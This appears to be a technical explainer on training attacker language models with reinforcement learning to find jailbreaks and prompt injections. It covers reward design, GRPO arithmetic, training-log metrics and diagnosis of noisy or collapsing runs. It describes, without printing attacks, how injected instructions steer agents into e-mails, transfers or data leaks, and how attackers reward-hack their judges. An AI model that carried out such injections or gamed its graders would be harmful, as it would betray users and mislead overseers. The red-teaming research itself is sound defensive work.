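# Diagnosing training instability and reward hacking in reinforcement learning for adversarial attacks on language models

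## How an attacker model is trained and what the training log records

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before an outsider does. An attack on a language model consists of text, such as a request worded to get help that the model ought to refuse (a jailbreak), or an instruction planted in a web page or email that an AI agent will read while working for someone else (a prompt injection). People still write many of these attacks by hand, but since 2022 developers have also used reinforcement learning to train language models to write them. The attacking model writes an attempt and receives a numerical score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

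The model being trained is the attacker, and the model it attacks is the target. A judge, which can be another model or an ordinary program, scores whether the attack caused the misbehaviour the attacker was aiming for. The attacker learns mainly from that score, which makes the training hard to interpret from outside, because a rising score can mean that the attacks are improving, that the attacker is repeating one attack with small changes, or that it has learned to fool the judge. Fooling the judge is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the measure of success without doing what the developers wanted. Training can also become unstable, and then scores swing or collapse for reasons that have more to do with the arithmetic of the updates than with the target's defences. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each number in the training log measures,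 which depends on how the training works.

### Why developers train attackers

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announces an attacker model of that name, gives the usual reasons for training one. Human red-teaming exercises take a long time to design and run, and they cannot supply the volume and variety of attacks needed to train a target to resist them.

Asking an ordinary model to write attacks is easier than training an attacker, but it mostly fails against a well-defended target. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a model without attack training was given one example per goal, about 1% of its jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo worked. That model had no safety training, so reluctance to write attacks does not explain the low success rate. *Learning to Attack and Defend*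 (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, similarly concludes that removing a model's safeguards does not by itself make it a good attacker.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in the company's web browser, explains why OpenAI chose reinforcement learning to train its attacker. Getting an agent to send an e-mail or make a bank transfer takes many steps, and success shows only at the end. Reinforcement learning can learn from such a late and rare signal. It can also use extra computing power to search further for attacks, much as a persistent human adversary keeps trying.

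### One training step

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, a benchmark for this kind of training, write the sequence as four random draws:

$$s_0 \sim \mathcal{D},\qquad a \sim \pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s_0),\qquad y \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s_0,a),\qquad r \sim \pi_\chi(\cdot\mid s_0,a,y)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of starting prompts, $\pi_\alpha$ the attacker, $\pi_\nu$ the target and $\pi_\chi$ the judge. In a run with explicit goals, the step goes like this:

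1. The training program draws a goal from a prepared list and puts it in the attacker's prompt ($s_0$).
2. The attacker writes an attack ($a$) one token, meaning a word or word piece, at a time. It samples each token from its own probabilities, so the same goal yields different attacks on different tries.
3. The target responds ($y$). The program needs only its output, so a commercial model behind an interface will do.
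4. The judge reads the response and returns a reward ($r$), often a number between 0 and 1.
5. After collecting many such attempts, the program adjusts the attacker's parameters so that the attacks with higher reward become more probable.

One complete attempt, from the goal to the score, is a rollout.

Real systems add to this loop. Bullwinkel and colleagues let the attacker converse with the target for several turns, treat each turn as a training example with its own reward, and stop the conversation early once the judge's score passes 0.9. OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser can submit a draft to a simulator, read a full trace of how the target would reason and act, and revise the draft, repeating these steps before committing to a final attack. The feedback enters the attacker's context as text, which gives it far more information than a single pass or fail.

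Judges vary more than any other part of the loop. Some are classifiers trained to recognise offensive text, and others are general language models that apply a written rubric. For certain goals, a short program is enough. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) gives the example of an agent that leaks financial data through an e-mail tool. A program can check the tool's records with little compute and get the same result every time.

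### From one classifier to a reward for every goal

The method goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The target was a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, and the attacker also started from Gopher. A smaller model, trained as a classifier, estimated the probability $p$ that the chatbot's reply was offensive. The attacker's reward was $-\log(1-p)$, which rises steeply as $p$ approaches 1, and a flat $-3$ for any output without a question mark, since the attacks were meant to be questions.

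Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to ask questions that draw offensive replies. They expected the attacker might settle on a few successful patterns, so they added a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. Without any training, the attacker's questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. In the run with the weakest penalty they tried, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word because the attacker had settled on one successful pattern.

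A single classifier also rewards any offensive reply, regardless of the attacker's intended goal. It hardly works for prompt injections, because the same action by an agent can be right for one user and wrong for another. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a language model to generate a long and varied list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no criterion. During training, a judge model checks the target's response against that criterion, and the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes the success reward. They multiplied this reward by other terms, including closeness to an example attack, difference from the attacker's earlier attempts, and a penalty for length. Because the terms are multiplied, an attacker that scores low on one loses most of the reward from the others.

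On prompt injections, the versions trained this way succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, against 2% for the untrained model. On jailbreaks, the success reward averaged the goal's own criterion with the score of a general moderation classifier, and the attackers mostly optimized for the moderation score. Beutel and colleagues also trained an attacker in the 2022 style, with the moderation score as its only measure of success. Its attack success rate, the share of attacks that a stated judge counts as successful, was 96% under the moderation classifier but zero under the goals' own criteria. Even the multi-step attackers, which had per-goal rewards, reached only 3% on that stricter measure. A success rate means very little unless the reader knows which judge was used, and Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker may be finding weaknesses in the grader.

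The method began in research papers, and at least one large developer now uses it routinely. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained attackers without a starting collection of attacks, to test defences against prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its attacker had found a new class of attacks on the Atlas agent and that the company had retrained the agent in response.

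GPT-Red followed in July 2026, trained with as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI trained it together with a collection of targets, which earned reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. In an internal copy of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Because GPT-5.6 had trained against this attacker, that figure probably makes it look somewhat more robust than it is. The technical paper *GPT-Red* (2026) also reports that the attacker has so far had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks against content policy. In the system card for its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes new rounds of testing with its latest internal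 attackers.

### How the update works: PPO and GRPO

The training step ends by adjusting the attacker's parameters, which requires a rule for the direction and size of the change. For years the standard rule was Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO divides each token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. It multiplies that ratio by the advantage, which is how much better the rollout did than expected, and uses clipping to remove the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39, worse than random behaviour, without clipping or any other penalty. PPO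 estimates how well a rollout should do using a value model trained alongside the main one.

For language models that value model is a burden, since it is typically about as large as the model in training. It also has to predict the outcome at every token when the reward usually arrives only at the last. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped it. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, runs several rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation. For attacker training, the prompt carries the goal, and the attacker writes a group of $G$ attacks with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The advantage of attack $i$ is

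$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. In the basic version every token of an attack gets the same advantage, so the update has no direct way of knowing which phrase did the work. Training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over goals:

$$J=\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G},\qquad J_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big]-\beta\,D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

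$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{p^{\text{new}}_{i,t}}{p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}},\qquad u_{i,t}=\frac{p^{\text{ref}}_{i,t}}{p^{\text{new}}_{i,t}},\qquad D_{i,t}=u_{i,t}-\log u_{i,t}-1$$

The symbols are these:

- $p^{\text{new}}_{i,t}$ is the probability that the attacker now gives to token number $t$ of attack $i$, given the goal and the tokens before it.
- $p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}$ is the probability that the same token had when the attacker wrote this batch of attacks.
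- $p^{\text{ref}}_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the reference model, normally the attacker before reinforcement learning began, and $u_{i,t}$ compares it with the current probability.
- $L_i$ is the length of attack $i$ in tokens, and $J_i$ is that attack's contribution to the total.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio. A value of 1.1 means that the update has made the token 10% more probable.
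- $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the band, and the function clip replaces any ratio outside the band with the nearest edge.
- $D_{i,t}$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the attacker's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the attacker has doubled the token's probability, it is about 0.19.
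- $\beta$ is the price of that movement.

The minimum makes the clipping one-sided. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, once a token in a successful attack has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. If an update accidentally makes that token less probable, the clipping does not limit the correction.

Suppose, for example, that the attacker makes eight attempts at one goal, and the judge gives 1 to two of them and 0 to the other six. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each success and 0.0625 for each failure, which adds up to 1.5 over the eight attempts. The standard deviation is the square root of 1.5/8, or 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they always do.

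(This follows Bullwinkel and colleagues, who divide by the group size. Software that divides by seven gets 0.463, +1.62 and −0.54.)

When rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantage of a success is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the share of successes in the group. In a group of eight, a lone success gets +2.65. If seven succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to each instance of the rarer outcome in a group. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

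GRPO differs from PPO in two ways that affect the log. PPO for language models usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO keeps it in a separate term, so a GRPO reward curve shows the judge's scores without the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length guide to these methods, notes that GRPO also relies on large groups. Shao and colleagues used 64 samples per question and set $\beta$ to 0.04.

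Software defaults now differ from that recipe. TRL, an open-source training library documented in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, sets $\beta$ to zero by default. It also no longer divides each output's contribution by the output's length, because doing so biased training with respect to length.

### What the log records

Most training software writes a row of numbers at every step or every few steps. For an attacker run, the useful ones are these.

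| Quantity | What the number is |
|---|---|
| Mean reward | The average reward over the rollouts in a batch, after weighting and adding up the components |
| Reward spread | The standard deviation of those rewards, across the whole batch or within groups |
| Share of uniform groups | The fraction of rollouts whose group had identical rewards throughout |
| Reward components | The mean and spread of each separate score, such as attack success or faithfulness to the goal |
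| Loss | The objective $J$ with its sign reversed, so that training pushes it down |
| Gradient norm | The overall size of the gradient, the list of adjustments that the batch calls for across all parameters |
| KL divergence | The average of $D_{i,t}$: how far the attacker has moved from the reference model |
| Token entropy | How spread out the attacker's probabilities are over the next token, on average. Certainty gives 0, an even choice between two tokens 0.69 |
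| Clipping rate | The share of tokens whose ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ left the band, so that the clip took effect |
| Output length | The average number of tokens per attack, usually with the share of attacks that hit the length limit |
| Share of well-formed outputs | The fraction of attacks that pass a check for readable text in the right format |

Training logs often report attack success rate next to mean reward, and the two are easy to confuse. They are equal when the judge scores every attack 0 or 1 and nothing else contributes to the reward. With a graded judge, they can differ. If every attack scores 0.4 and the success threshold is 0.5, the mean reward is 0.4 and the success rate is zero.

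Metric names cause a worse problem, because the same name can refer to different quantities. In early 2025, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, `reward_std` meant the average spread of rewards within groups. TRL now computes it over the full batch, while Swift, another training library, still computes it group by group. If a batch has two groups, one in which all eight attacks succeed and one in which all eight fail, the spread over the full batch is 0.5, which looks healthy. But the spread within each group is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from either. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026) calls within-group spread the most important number in a GRPO run and directs readers to `reward_std` for it. Since `reward_std` no longer measures within-group spread in the current version of TRL, the share of groups with identical rewards (`frac_reward_zero_std`)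 is a safer guide.

KL divergence is similarly ambiguous. TRL's `kl` compares the attacker with the reference model, so it measures total drift since the start of training. The `approx_kl` in *Training Metrics*, the documentation of another library, RLinf, compares the model before and after an update, so it measures the change from a single update. A run can therefore reach a high `kl` even if `approx_kl` stays low. "Clipped" is also ambiguous, since TRL's `completions/clipped_ratio` measures how many outputs were cut off at the length limit, not the clipping of probability ratios.

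Some columns are blank or uninformative because of how the run is configured. TRL logs `kl` only when $\beta$ is above zero, so a run on default settings has no KL curve. The clipping rate is of little use unless the trainer makes at least two updates on the same batch. On the first update the old and new models are identical, so every ratio is 1 and none falls outside the clipping range. TRL makes one update per batch by default.

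TRL does not log the share of well-formed outputs by default, so a team has to build its own check. Perez and colleagues looked for a question mark. Zheng and colleagues run a gibberish detector and exclude attacks that fail it from their evaluation. Bullwinkel and colleagues look for headings, code blocks and numbered lists, because these tend to mean that the attacker has started answering the harmful request itself instead of getting the target to answer it. A team can add any of these checks as an extra reward function, and TRL will then log its mean and spread.

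None of these columns contains the attacks. Zheng and colleagues store every rollout in full, including the starting prompt, the attack, the response and the judge's report. Without such a record, nobody can later read what earned the reward.

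## What loss and reward curves measure, and how much noise is normal

In reinforcement learning, the direction of the loss curve is almost no guide to whether an attacker is improving. People who have trained models on labelled examples tend to look at the loss first, because there it measures the model's error on a fixed set of examples, and a falling curve means the model is improving. Reinforcement learning software plots a different quantity under the same name.

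The reward curve is more informative than the loss curve. But each point averages a fairly small number of attempts, so the curve fluctuates even in a healthy run, and working out how much fluctuation to expect takes some arithmetic.

### Why the loss does not measure performance

*Part 3* of OpenAI's Spinning Up guide to reinforcement learning states that in policy gradient training "the loss function means nothing," for two reasons. First, the attacker writes new attacks after each update, so the losses at steps 100 and 200 come from different data. Second, the loss does not estimate expected reward, even on average. Following its gradient raises expected reward, but only at the current parameters and with attacks that the current model wrote. After one step on a batch, following the gradient on that batch may no longer raise expected reward, and pushing the loss ever lower usually ruins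 performance.

The loss can fall while the attacker's performance gets worse. In the simplest version of the method, an attack with probability $p$ and advantage $\hat{A}$ contributes $-\hat{A}\log p$ to the loss. For a failed attack, $\hat{A}$ is negative, so the contribution falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by making that one attack less likely, whether the attacker now writes something better or gibberish.

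GRPO's clipping limits how low the loss can go. If all attacks have the same length and there is no KL penalty, the lowest loss a group can reach is $-\varepsilon$ times its mean absolute advantage. With yes-or-no rewards, this equals $-2\varepsilon\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is now the share of successes in the group. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the lowest loss for a group of eight is −0.13 with either one success or seven. An attacker that nearly always fails can therefore have the same loss curve as one that nearly always succeeds.

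### Why GRPO's loss starts at zero

On the first update after a batch of attacks, every probability ratio is 1, so each attack contributes its advantage, and the advantages in a group sum to zero. The loss is therefore zero however good or bad the attacks were, ignoring the KL penalty and differences in length. A default TRL run makes only one update per batch, so this is true at every step.

The gradient can be nonzero even when the advantages sum to zero. Suppose a group of eight attacks contains four that use phrasing A and four that use phrasing B. Two of the A attacks succeed and the other six attacks fail. The advantages are +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure, so they add up to +2.31 for A and −2.31 for B, and the update makes A more likely and B less likely. TRL's formula, as Hugging Face documents it, divides each token's probability by a copy of itself that the gradient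 calculation treats as a constant. The ratio therefore always equals 1 but still has a nonzero gradient.

A training log that one user posted in the Hugging Face forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* shows this in practice. Another user multiplied the final KL divergence, 0.00055, by $\beta$, 0.04, and got 0.000022, almost exactly the reported final loss. The gradient norm stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12, so the model's parameters were changing throughout.

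If the trainer makes several updates per batch, the loss usually dips below zero during those updates and starts again from zero with the next batch, so there is no reason to expect a long-run trend. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from a course on training language models with reinforcement learning, lists a decreasing policy loss as healthy and a diverging one as unhealthy. The advice about divergence is sound, but for GRPO, treating a decreasing loss as healthy is hard to reconcile with the formula. Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a summary of a textbook chapter, treats the loss mainly as a sanity check, which is more accurate.

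### How output length and the KL penalty move the loss

In practice the loss drifts away from zero, partly because outputs vary in length. The original GRPO formula averages over each attack's own tokens first, so an attack with an advantage of +1.73 contributes the same amount at thirty tokens as at sixty. TRL's default takes a single average over the tokens of all attacks, which gives longer attacks more weight.

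In a group with two successes and six failures, the loss under TRL's default is −0.35 if the successes are 60 tokens long and the failures 30, and +0.25 if the lengths are swapped. The success rate is 25% in both cases. With one update per batch and no KL penalty, the sign of the loss mostly shows whether the better attacks were longer or shorter than the rest.

TRL also offers a version that divides by a constant, usually the maximum output length. At TRL's default maximum of 256 tokens, the −0.35 becomes −0.05. In Lambert's similar example with two short outputs, the same token-level losses average to 2.35, 2.2 or 1.65 depending on the method. Loss values from runs with different settings are not comparable.

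The original formula keeps the loss at zero but is not the better version. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that it artificially lengthens outputs during training, especially incorrect ones. Dividing by length spreads the penalty for a failure over its tokens, so each token in a long failure is penalized less than in a short one. It also rewards each token in a short success more than in a long one, which is why Lambert describes it as a possible bias against long outputs. Both effects can occur in the same run, and neither shows in the loss.

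The KL penalty is the other common cause. It adds $\beta$ times the average divergence to the loss, and the divergence normally grows as the attacker learns. *Practical Exercise*, by mlabonne for a Hugging Face course, trains a small model to write text of a set length. The reward rose towards its maximum while the loss started at zero and climbed, and the exercise tells students to expect this. The climb shows only that the model has moved away from where it began, so an attacker that drifted into nonsense would produce it too.

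### When a falling loss is bad news

The KL penalty can also make the loss fall while the attacker is losing what it had learned. Suppose an attacker learned something early on but then stops succeeding altogether, perhaps because the developers strengthened the target. Every group now has eight equal rewards, so only the KL penalty still has a gradient. Manning's summary describes how the penalty becomes the main training signal once rewards vanish. The updates pull the attacker back towards its starting behaviour, the divergence shrinks, and the loss declines smoothly, which looks like convergence.

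Attack length can make the loss misleading in a similar way. If the judge scores long attacks too highly, the high-scoring attacks will be longer than the others, and under TRL's default averaging the loss will fall as that difference in length grows.

von Csefalvay adds the case of a model whose outputs have all become similarly mediocre, so that the advantages shrink and the loss shrinks with them. This needs a qualification. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group, so small differences between scores still produce full-sized advantages, and the advantages disappear only when the scores are practically identical. The loss therefore gives no gradual warning, and the share of uniform groups is the better number to watch. von Csefalvay also writes that the loss can rise because the attacker's preferred outputs run into the clipping limit. By the formula, clipping stops the loss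 from falling further on those outputs but does not push it up.

A rising loss is harmless when the KL term accounts for the rise and the attacks are still readable and varied, or when successful attacks have become shorter than failed ones. Multiplying the logged KL divergence by $\beta$ shows how much the KL term contributes, and comparing the lengths of successful and failed attacks checks the second case. A loss that suddenly becomes infinite, or many times its usual size, is worth investigating because training may be starting to diverge.

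### How much a success rate varies by chance

OpenAI's Spinning Up recommends watching the average return, which for an attacker means the average reward. This average measures something useful, but it depends on the training judge's scores, and an independent score may differ. It is also calculated from a small sample.

Suppose that the judge scores each rollout 1 or 0 and that the probability of a 1 is $p$. A success lies $1-p$ above the mean and a failure lies $p$ below it, so the variance of one score is

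$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

Variances of independent scores add up. The sum of $n$ scores has variance $np(1-p)$, and dividing the sum by $n$ to get the success rate divides its variance by $n^2$. The standard error, meaning the typical distance between the observed success rate and the true one, is therefore

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For yes-or-no tests of language models, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the standard error as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ is the number of trials. The attackers in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* trained on 64 rollouts per batch, with 8 rollouts for each of 8 goals. At a success rate of one half, the standard error for one batch is $\sqrt{0.25/64}$, or about 0.06.

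But this assumes that the 64 rollouts are independent, which is rarely true. Some goals are easy and others nearly impossible, so rollouts for the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. If all eight rollouts for each goal have the same outcome, the batch has only eight independent results, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/8}$, or 0.18. Miller describes the same problem with test questions that come in related groups. The correct standard error lies between the values for fully independent and fully correlated results. On one reading-comprehension test, it was about three times the value calculated by assuming independence.

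For $g$ goals with $m$ rollouts each, the general formula is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{gm}\,\big[1+(m-1)c\big]}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between two rollouts for the same goal. Setting $c$ to 0 gives the independent case and setting it to 1 gives the case of complete agreement. Miller also works through a middle case in which difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain. Differences between questions then account for 1/12 of the total variance of 1/4, which makes $c$ equal to one third. For the attacker's batch, this gives a standard error of 0.11.

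| Rollouts for the same goal | Standard error | Range containing about 95% of steps | Groups with identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (all goals equally hard) | 0.06 | 0.38 to 0.62 | under 1% |
| Difficulty spread evenly | 0.11 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 22% |
| All eight agree | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 100% |

TRL logs the share of uniform groups, so comparing it with the last column quickly shows which row applies. If a run with a success rate near one half has 30% uniform groups, its rollouts are far from independent and 0.06 is much too strict a standard.

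These ranges are wide. In the middle row, the difference between two consecutive steps has a standard error of 0.16, so a drop in success rate from 0.6 to 0.4 in one step is within normal noise. About one step in twenty will also fall outside the 95% range by chance, so a run of several hundred steps will contain many points that look alarming.

Adding rollouts for the same goals barely reduces the noise. In the evenly spread case, an unlimited number of rollouts for eight goals would lower the standard error only from 0.11 to 0.10, because the variation from sampling just eight goals would remain. Using 32 goals with eight rollouts each would halve the original 0.11.

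The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The program draws a fresh, random set of goals at each step, and the goals are not near-copies of one another.
- The attacker's true success rate changes little over the steps being compared, and the target and the judge stay the same.
- Scores are 0 or 1.
- There are enough goals for the bell curve to be a fair approximation. With eight goals that all go one way or the other it is a rough one, since the success rate can take only nine values.

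The standard error describes scatter around one run's trend and does not cover differences between runs. According to Manning's summary, results can vary noticeably from one seed to another.

### Telling erratic and unusually smooth curves from ordinary ones

A reward curve is erratic if its swings are larger than the expected noise and unusually smooth if they are smaller, so calling a curve either one requires an estimate of that noise.

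A team that has stored its rollouts can run the comparison without guessing $c$:

1. Choose a stretch of about thirty steps without an obvious jump in the trend.
2. For each step, work out the average score for each goal. With eight goals, the standard deviation of those eight averages divided by $\sqrt{8}$ estimates the expected noise. Square the results, average them over the stretch and take the square root.
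3. Subtract each step's overall score from the next step's. The standard deviation of these differences divided by $\sqrt{2}$ is the observed noise. Working with differences removes most of a slow trend.
4. Divide the observed noise by the expected noise.

A ratio near 1 is normal. With thirty steps, chance alone can easily put it between about 0.7 and 1.3, so only values well outside that range deserve attention.

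Whether a curve looks erratic can depend on the estimate of expected noise. Suppose the observed noise is 0.11. The ratio of observed to expected noise is 1.8 using the independent figure of 0.06, which makes the curve look erratic, and 0.64 using the complete-agreement figure of 0.18, which makes it look rather smooth. If difficulty is in fact spread evenly, the ratio is 1 and the observed noise is what we should expect.

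A low ratio often has a harmless cause, and the most common is probably smoothing in the dashboard. Averaging ten independent steps cuts the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, from 0.11 to 0.04. Manning's plots add a moving average over the last 25% of values, which makes trends easier to see but hides nearly all of the step-to-step noise. The test requires unsmoothed values from every step. Turning off smoothing in the dashboard may not provide them, because TRL by default logs only every ten steps and averages the steps in between.

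Graded scores also make a curve smoother. For scores between 0 and 1 with a given average, the variance is largest when every score is 0 or 1. If scores are instead spread evenly over the range, the standard error for 64 independent rollouts drops from 0.06 to 0.04. Miller points out that the formula for yes-or-no scores gives error bars that are too wide for fractional scores, and he finds this mistake in the published results for Meta's Llama 3 models. Calculating the noise from the actual scores, as in the steps above, avoids this mistake.

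Some training programs and most evaluation scripts use the same goals at every step. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise due to sampling different answers to a given question from the noise due to sampling the questions themselves. A curve measured on fixed goals contains only the first kind. In the evenly spread example, keeping the same eight goals would reduce the visible noise from 0.11 to 0.05, and if each goal either always succeeded or always failed, the curve would be flat. Such a curve can look precise and still be a poor estimate of how the attacker would do on other goals.

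Fixed goals are still the right choice for comparing two attackers, because both then face the same easy and hard cases. Wang compared two training runs on the same 500 software problems, and one run's curve stayed above the other's throughout. An analysis that didn't pair the results by problem could not reliably tell the runs apart. Pairing them put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised that to 3.5.

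Noise also shrinks as the success rate approaches 0 or 1. At a success rate of 0.95, 64 independent rollouts have a standard error of 0.03, about half the value at a success rate of 0.5. Larger batches also reduce noise, as does giving every batch the same mix of easy and hard goals. If none of these explains a low ratio, missing signal and saturation are the next things to check.

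## Erratic curves: divergence, conflicting rewards and a target that changes

When a reward curve swings much more than sampling noise can explain, the attacker's real success rate is probably changing. The cause can be the training software, the reward, the attacker's updates or the target, and a fix for one usually doesn't fix the others. For instance, lowering the learning rate does not help if the target has become harder to attack.

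Researchers have studied numerical faults and entropy surges closely, but in models learning mathematics or tool use. The evidence on runaway length, conflicting rewards and co-training comes from attacker models.

### Telling noise, oscillation and collapse apart

Noise moves each point independently, so a high success rate at one step does not help predict the rate at the next. In an oscillation, a long run of steps with high success rates is followed by a long run with low ones. In a collapse, the rate falls and does not recover.

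The test for excess noise compares each step with the next, so it can miss a slow oscillation. Suppose the true success rate drifts from 0.35 up to 0.65 and back every sixty steps. Neighbouring steps then differ by less than 0.02, which is too little to detect against a sampling error of 0.16. Averaging over blocks of ten steps reveals the oscillation. With eight goals per step that range evenly from impossible to certain, noise alone would give those averages a standard deviation of about 0.035, while the oscillation gives them one of about 0.10.

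Before blaming the attacker for a fall in reward, researchers should also run the current attacker and a checkpoint (a copy saved before the fall) on the same goals, with today's target and judge. If the checkpoint still does well, the attacker has got worse. If both do badly, the target or the judge has changed, which can happen without warning when either is a commercial model behind an interface.

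Problems can also build up while reward looks normal. Zheng, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team (*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, 2025) call training stable only if reward and benchmark scores both rise steadily and the model's internal state changes smoothly. They track that state through token entropy and the gap between the probabilities that two programs give to the same text, a gap that can itself ruin a run.

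### Numerical mismatch between generating and training

Most large training systems use one program, such as vLLM, to generate text quickly and another to calculate the gradients. Both hold a copy of the same model, and in exact arithmetic they would give every token the same probability. But computers round intermediate results, and the two programs add numbers in different orders, so their probabilities differ slightly.

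Most of the resulting differences are tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small average gap for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but for a few tokens the two log probabilities differed by nearly 1, meaning one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, are affected more because the two programs may pick different sub-networks.

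The update assumes that the attacks came from the model it is adjusting. Write $q_t$ for the probability that the generating program gave to token $t$, and let $p^{\text{old}}_t$ be the training program's figure for the same model. The true ratio between the updated model and the one that wrote the attack is

$$\frac{p^{\text{new}}_t}{q_t}=\frac{p^{\text{old}}_t}{q_t}\times\frac{p^{\text{new}}_t}{p^{\text{old}}_t}$$

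The fraction $p^{\text{old}}_t/q_t$ is the mismatch, and $p^{\text{new}}_t/p^{\text{old}}_t$ is the ordinary GRPO ratio. The usual clipping acts only on the GRPO ratio, so it does not change the mismatch.

Small errors also compound over an attack, because the ratio for the whole attack is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If every token's ratio is 1% too high, the ratio for a 500-token attack is too high by a factor of 145. Token-by-token training in effect replaces the product with one plus the sum of the token errors, which gives a factor of 6. The two are close only when the total error is small. At 0.1% per token, the product gives 1.65 and the sum gives 1.5. In practice, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Li and Liu (2025) distinguish bias, which pushes the model towards the wrong solution, from variance, which brings learning to a halt. In their analysis, correcting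 token by token leaves a bias that can grow with the square of the output's length. Correcting whole outputs removes the bias, but the variance can then grow exponentially with length.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance, began studying the problem after four GRPO runs failed in September 2025. Each run trained a 14-billion-parameter model to reason with tools over several turns. Learning went well for a while, then the gradient norm exploded and the model broke down. The standard fixes did not work. Some of the runs made only one update per batch, so stale rollouts could not explain the failures, and the group looked for a cause in the software. The group has since revised its post to limit its claims to the runs that support them.

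Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba tested the idea on mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They deliberately made the mismatch large by generating text at lower numerical precision than they used for training. Training was most stable with a correction for the mismatch and one update per batch. When they removed the correction, the run collapsed quickly and entropy dropped sharply. With several updates per batch, stable training also required clipping and replaying the original choice of sub-networks. Leaving out either led to an early collapse.

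The most direct evidence comes from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, which changed only the generator, using one that reproduces the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. On mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter model, the ordinary run improved until about step 280, and then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The run without mismatch kept improving and reached 0.753, so mismatch caused the ordinary run's collapse.

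The same experiments show that the standard log can be misleading. In a GRPO run with the smaller model, where the trainer recalculated the old probabilities itself, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then fell to almost zero after step 1,665. The KL divergence between the old and the updated model, which RLinf logs as `approx_kl`, stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, and the gradient norm spiked even later. When the trainer used the generator's probabilities as the old ones, the KL estimates rose, but reward fell to about 0.4 without comparable loss spikes. A stable gradient norm therefore does not rule out the software as the cause. Logging the average and largest gaps between the trainer's and the generator's log-probabilities is a more direct check.

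A widening gap still doesn't prove that mismatch came first. Zhang, Li and colleagues found in *Beyond Precision* (2025) that gradient noise and mismatch increase together during training. A follow-up paper, also called *Beyond Precision* (2026), adds that smaller updates suppress the mismatch. So the gap could widen in a run that is already going wrong for another reason, and a lower learning rate could narrow it whatever the original fault was.

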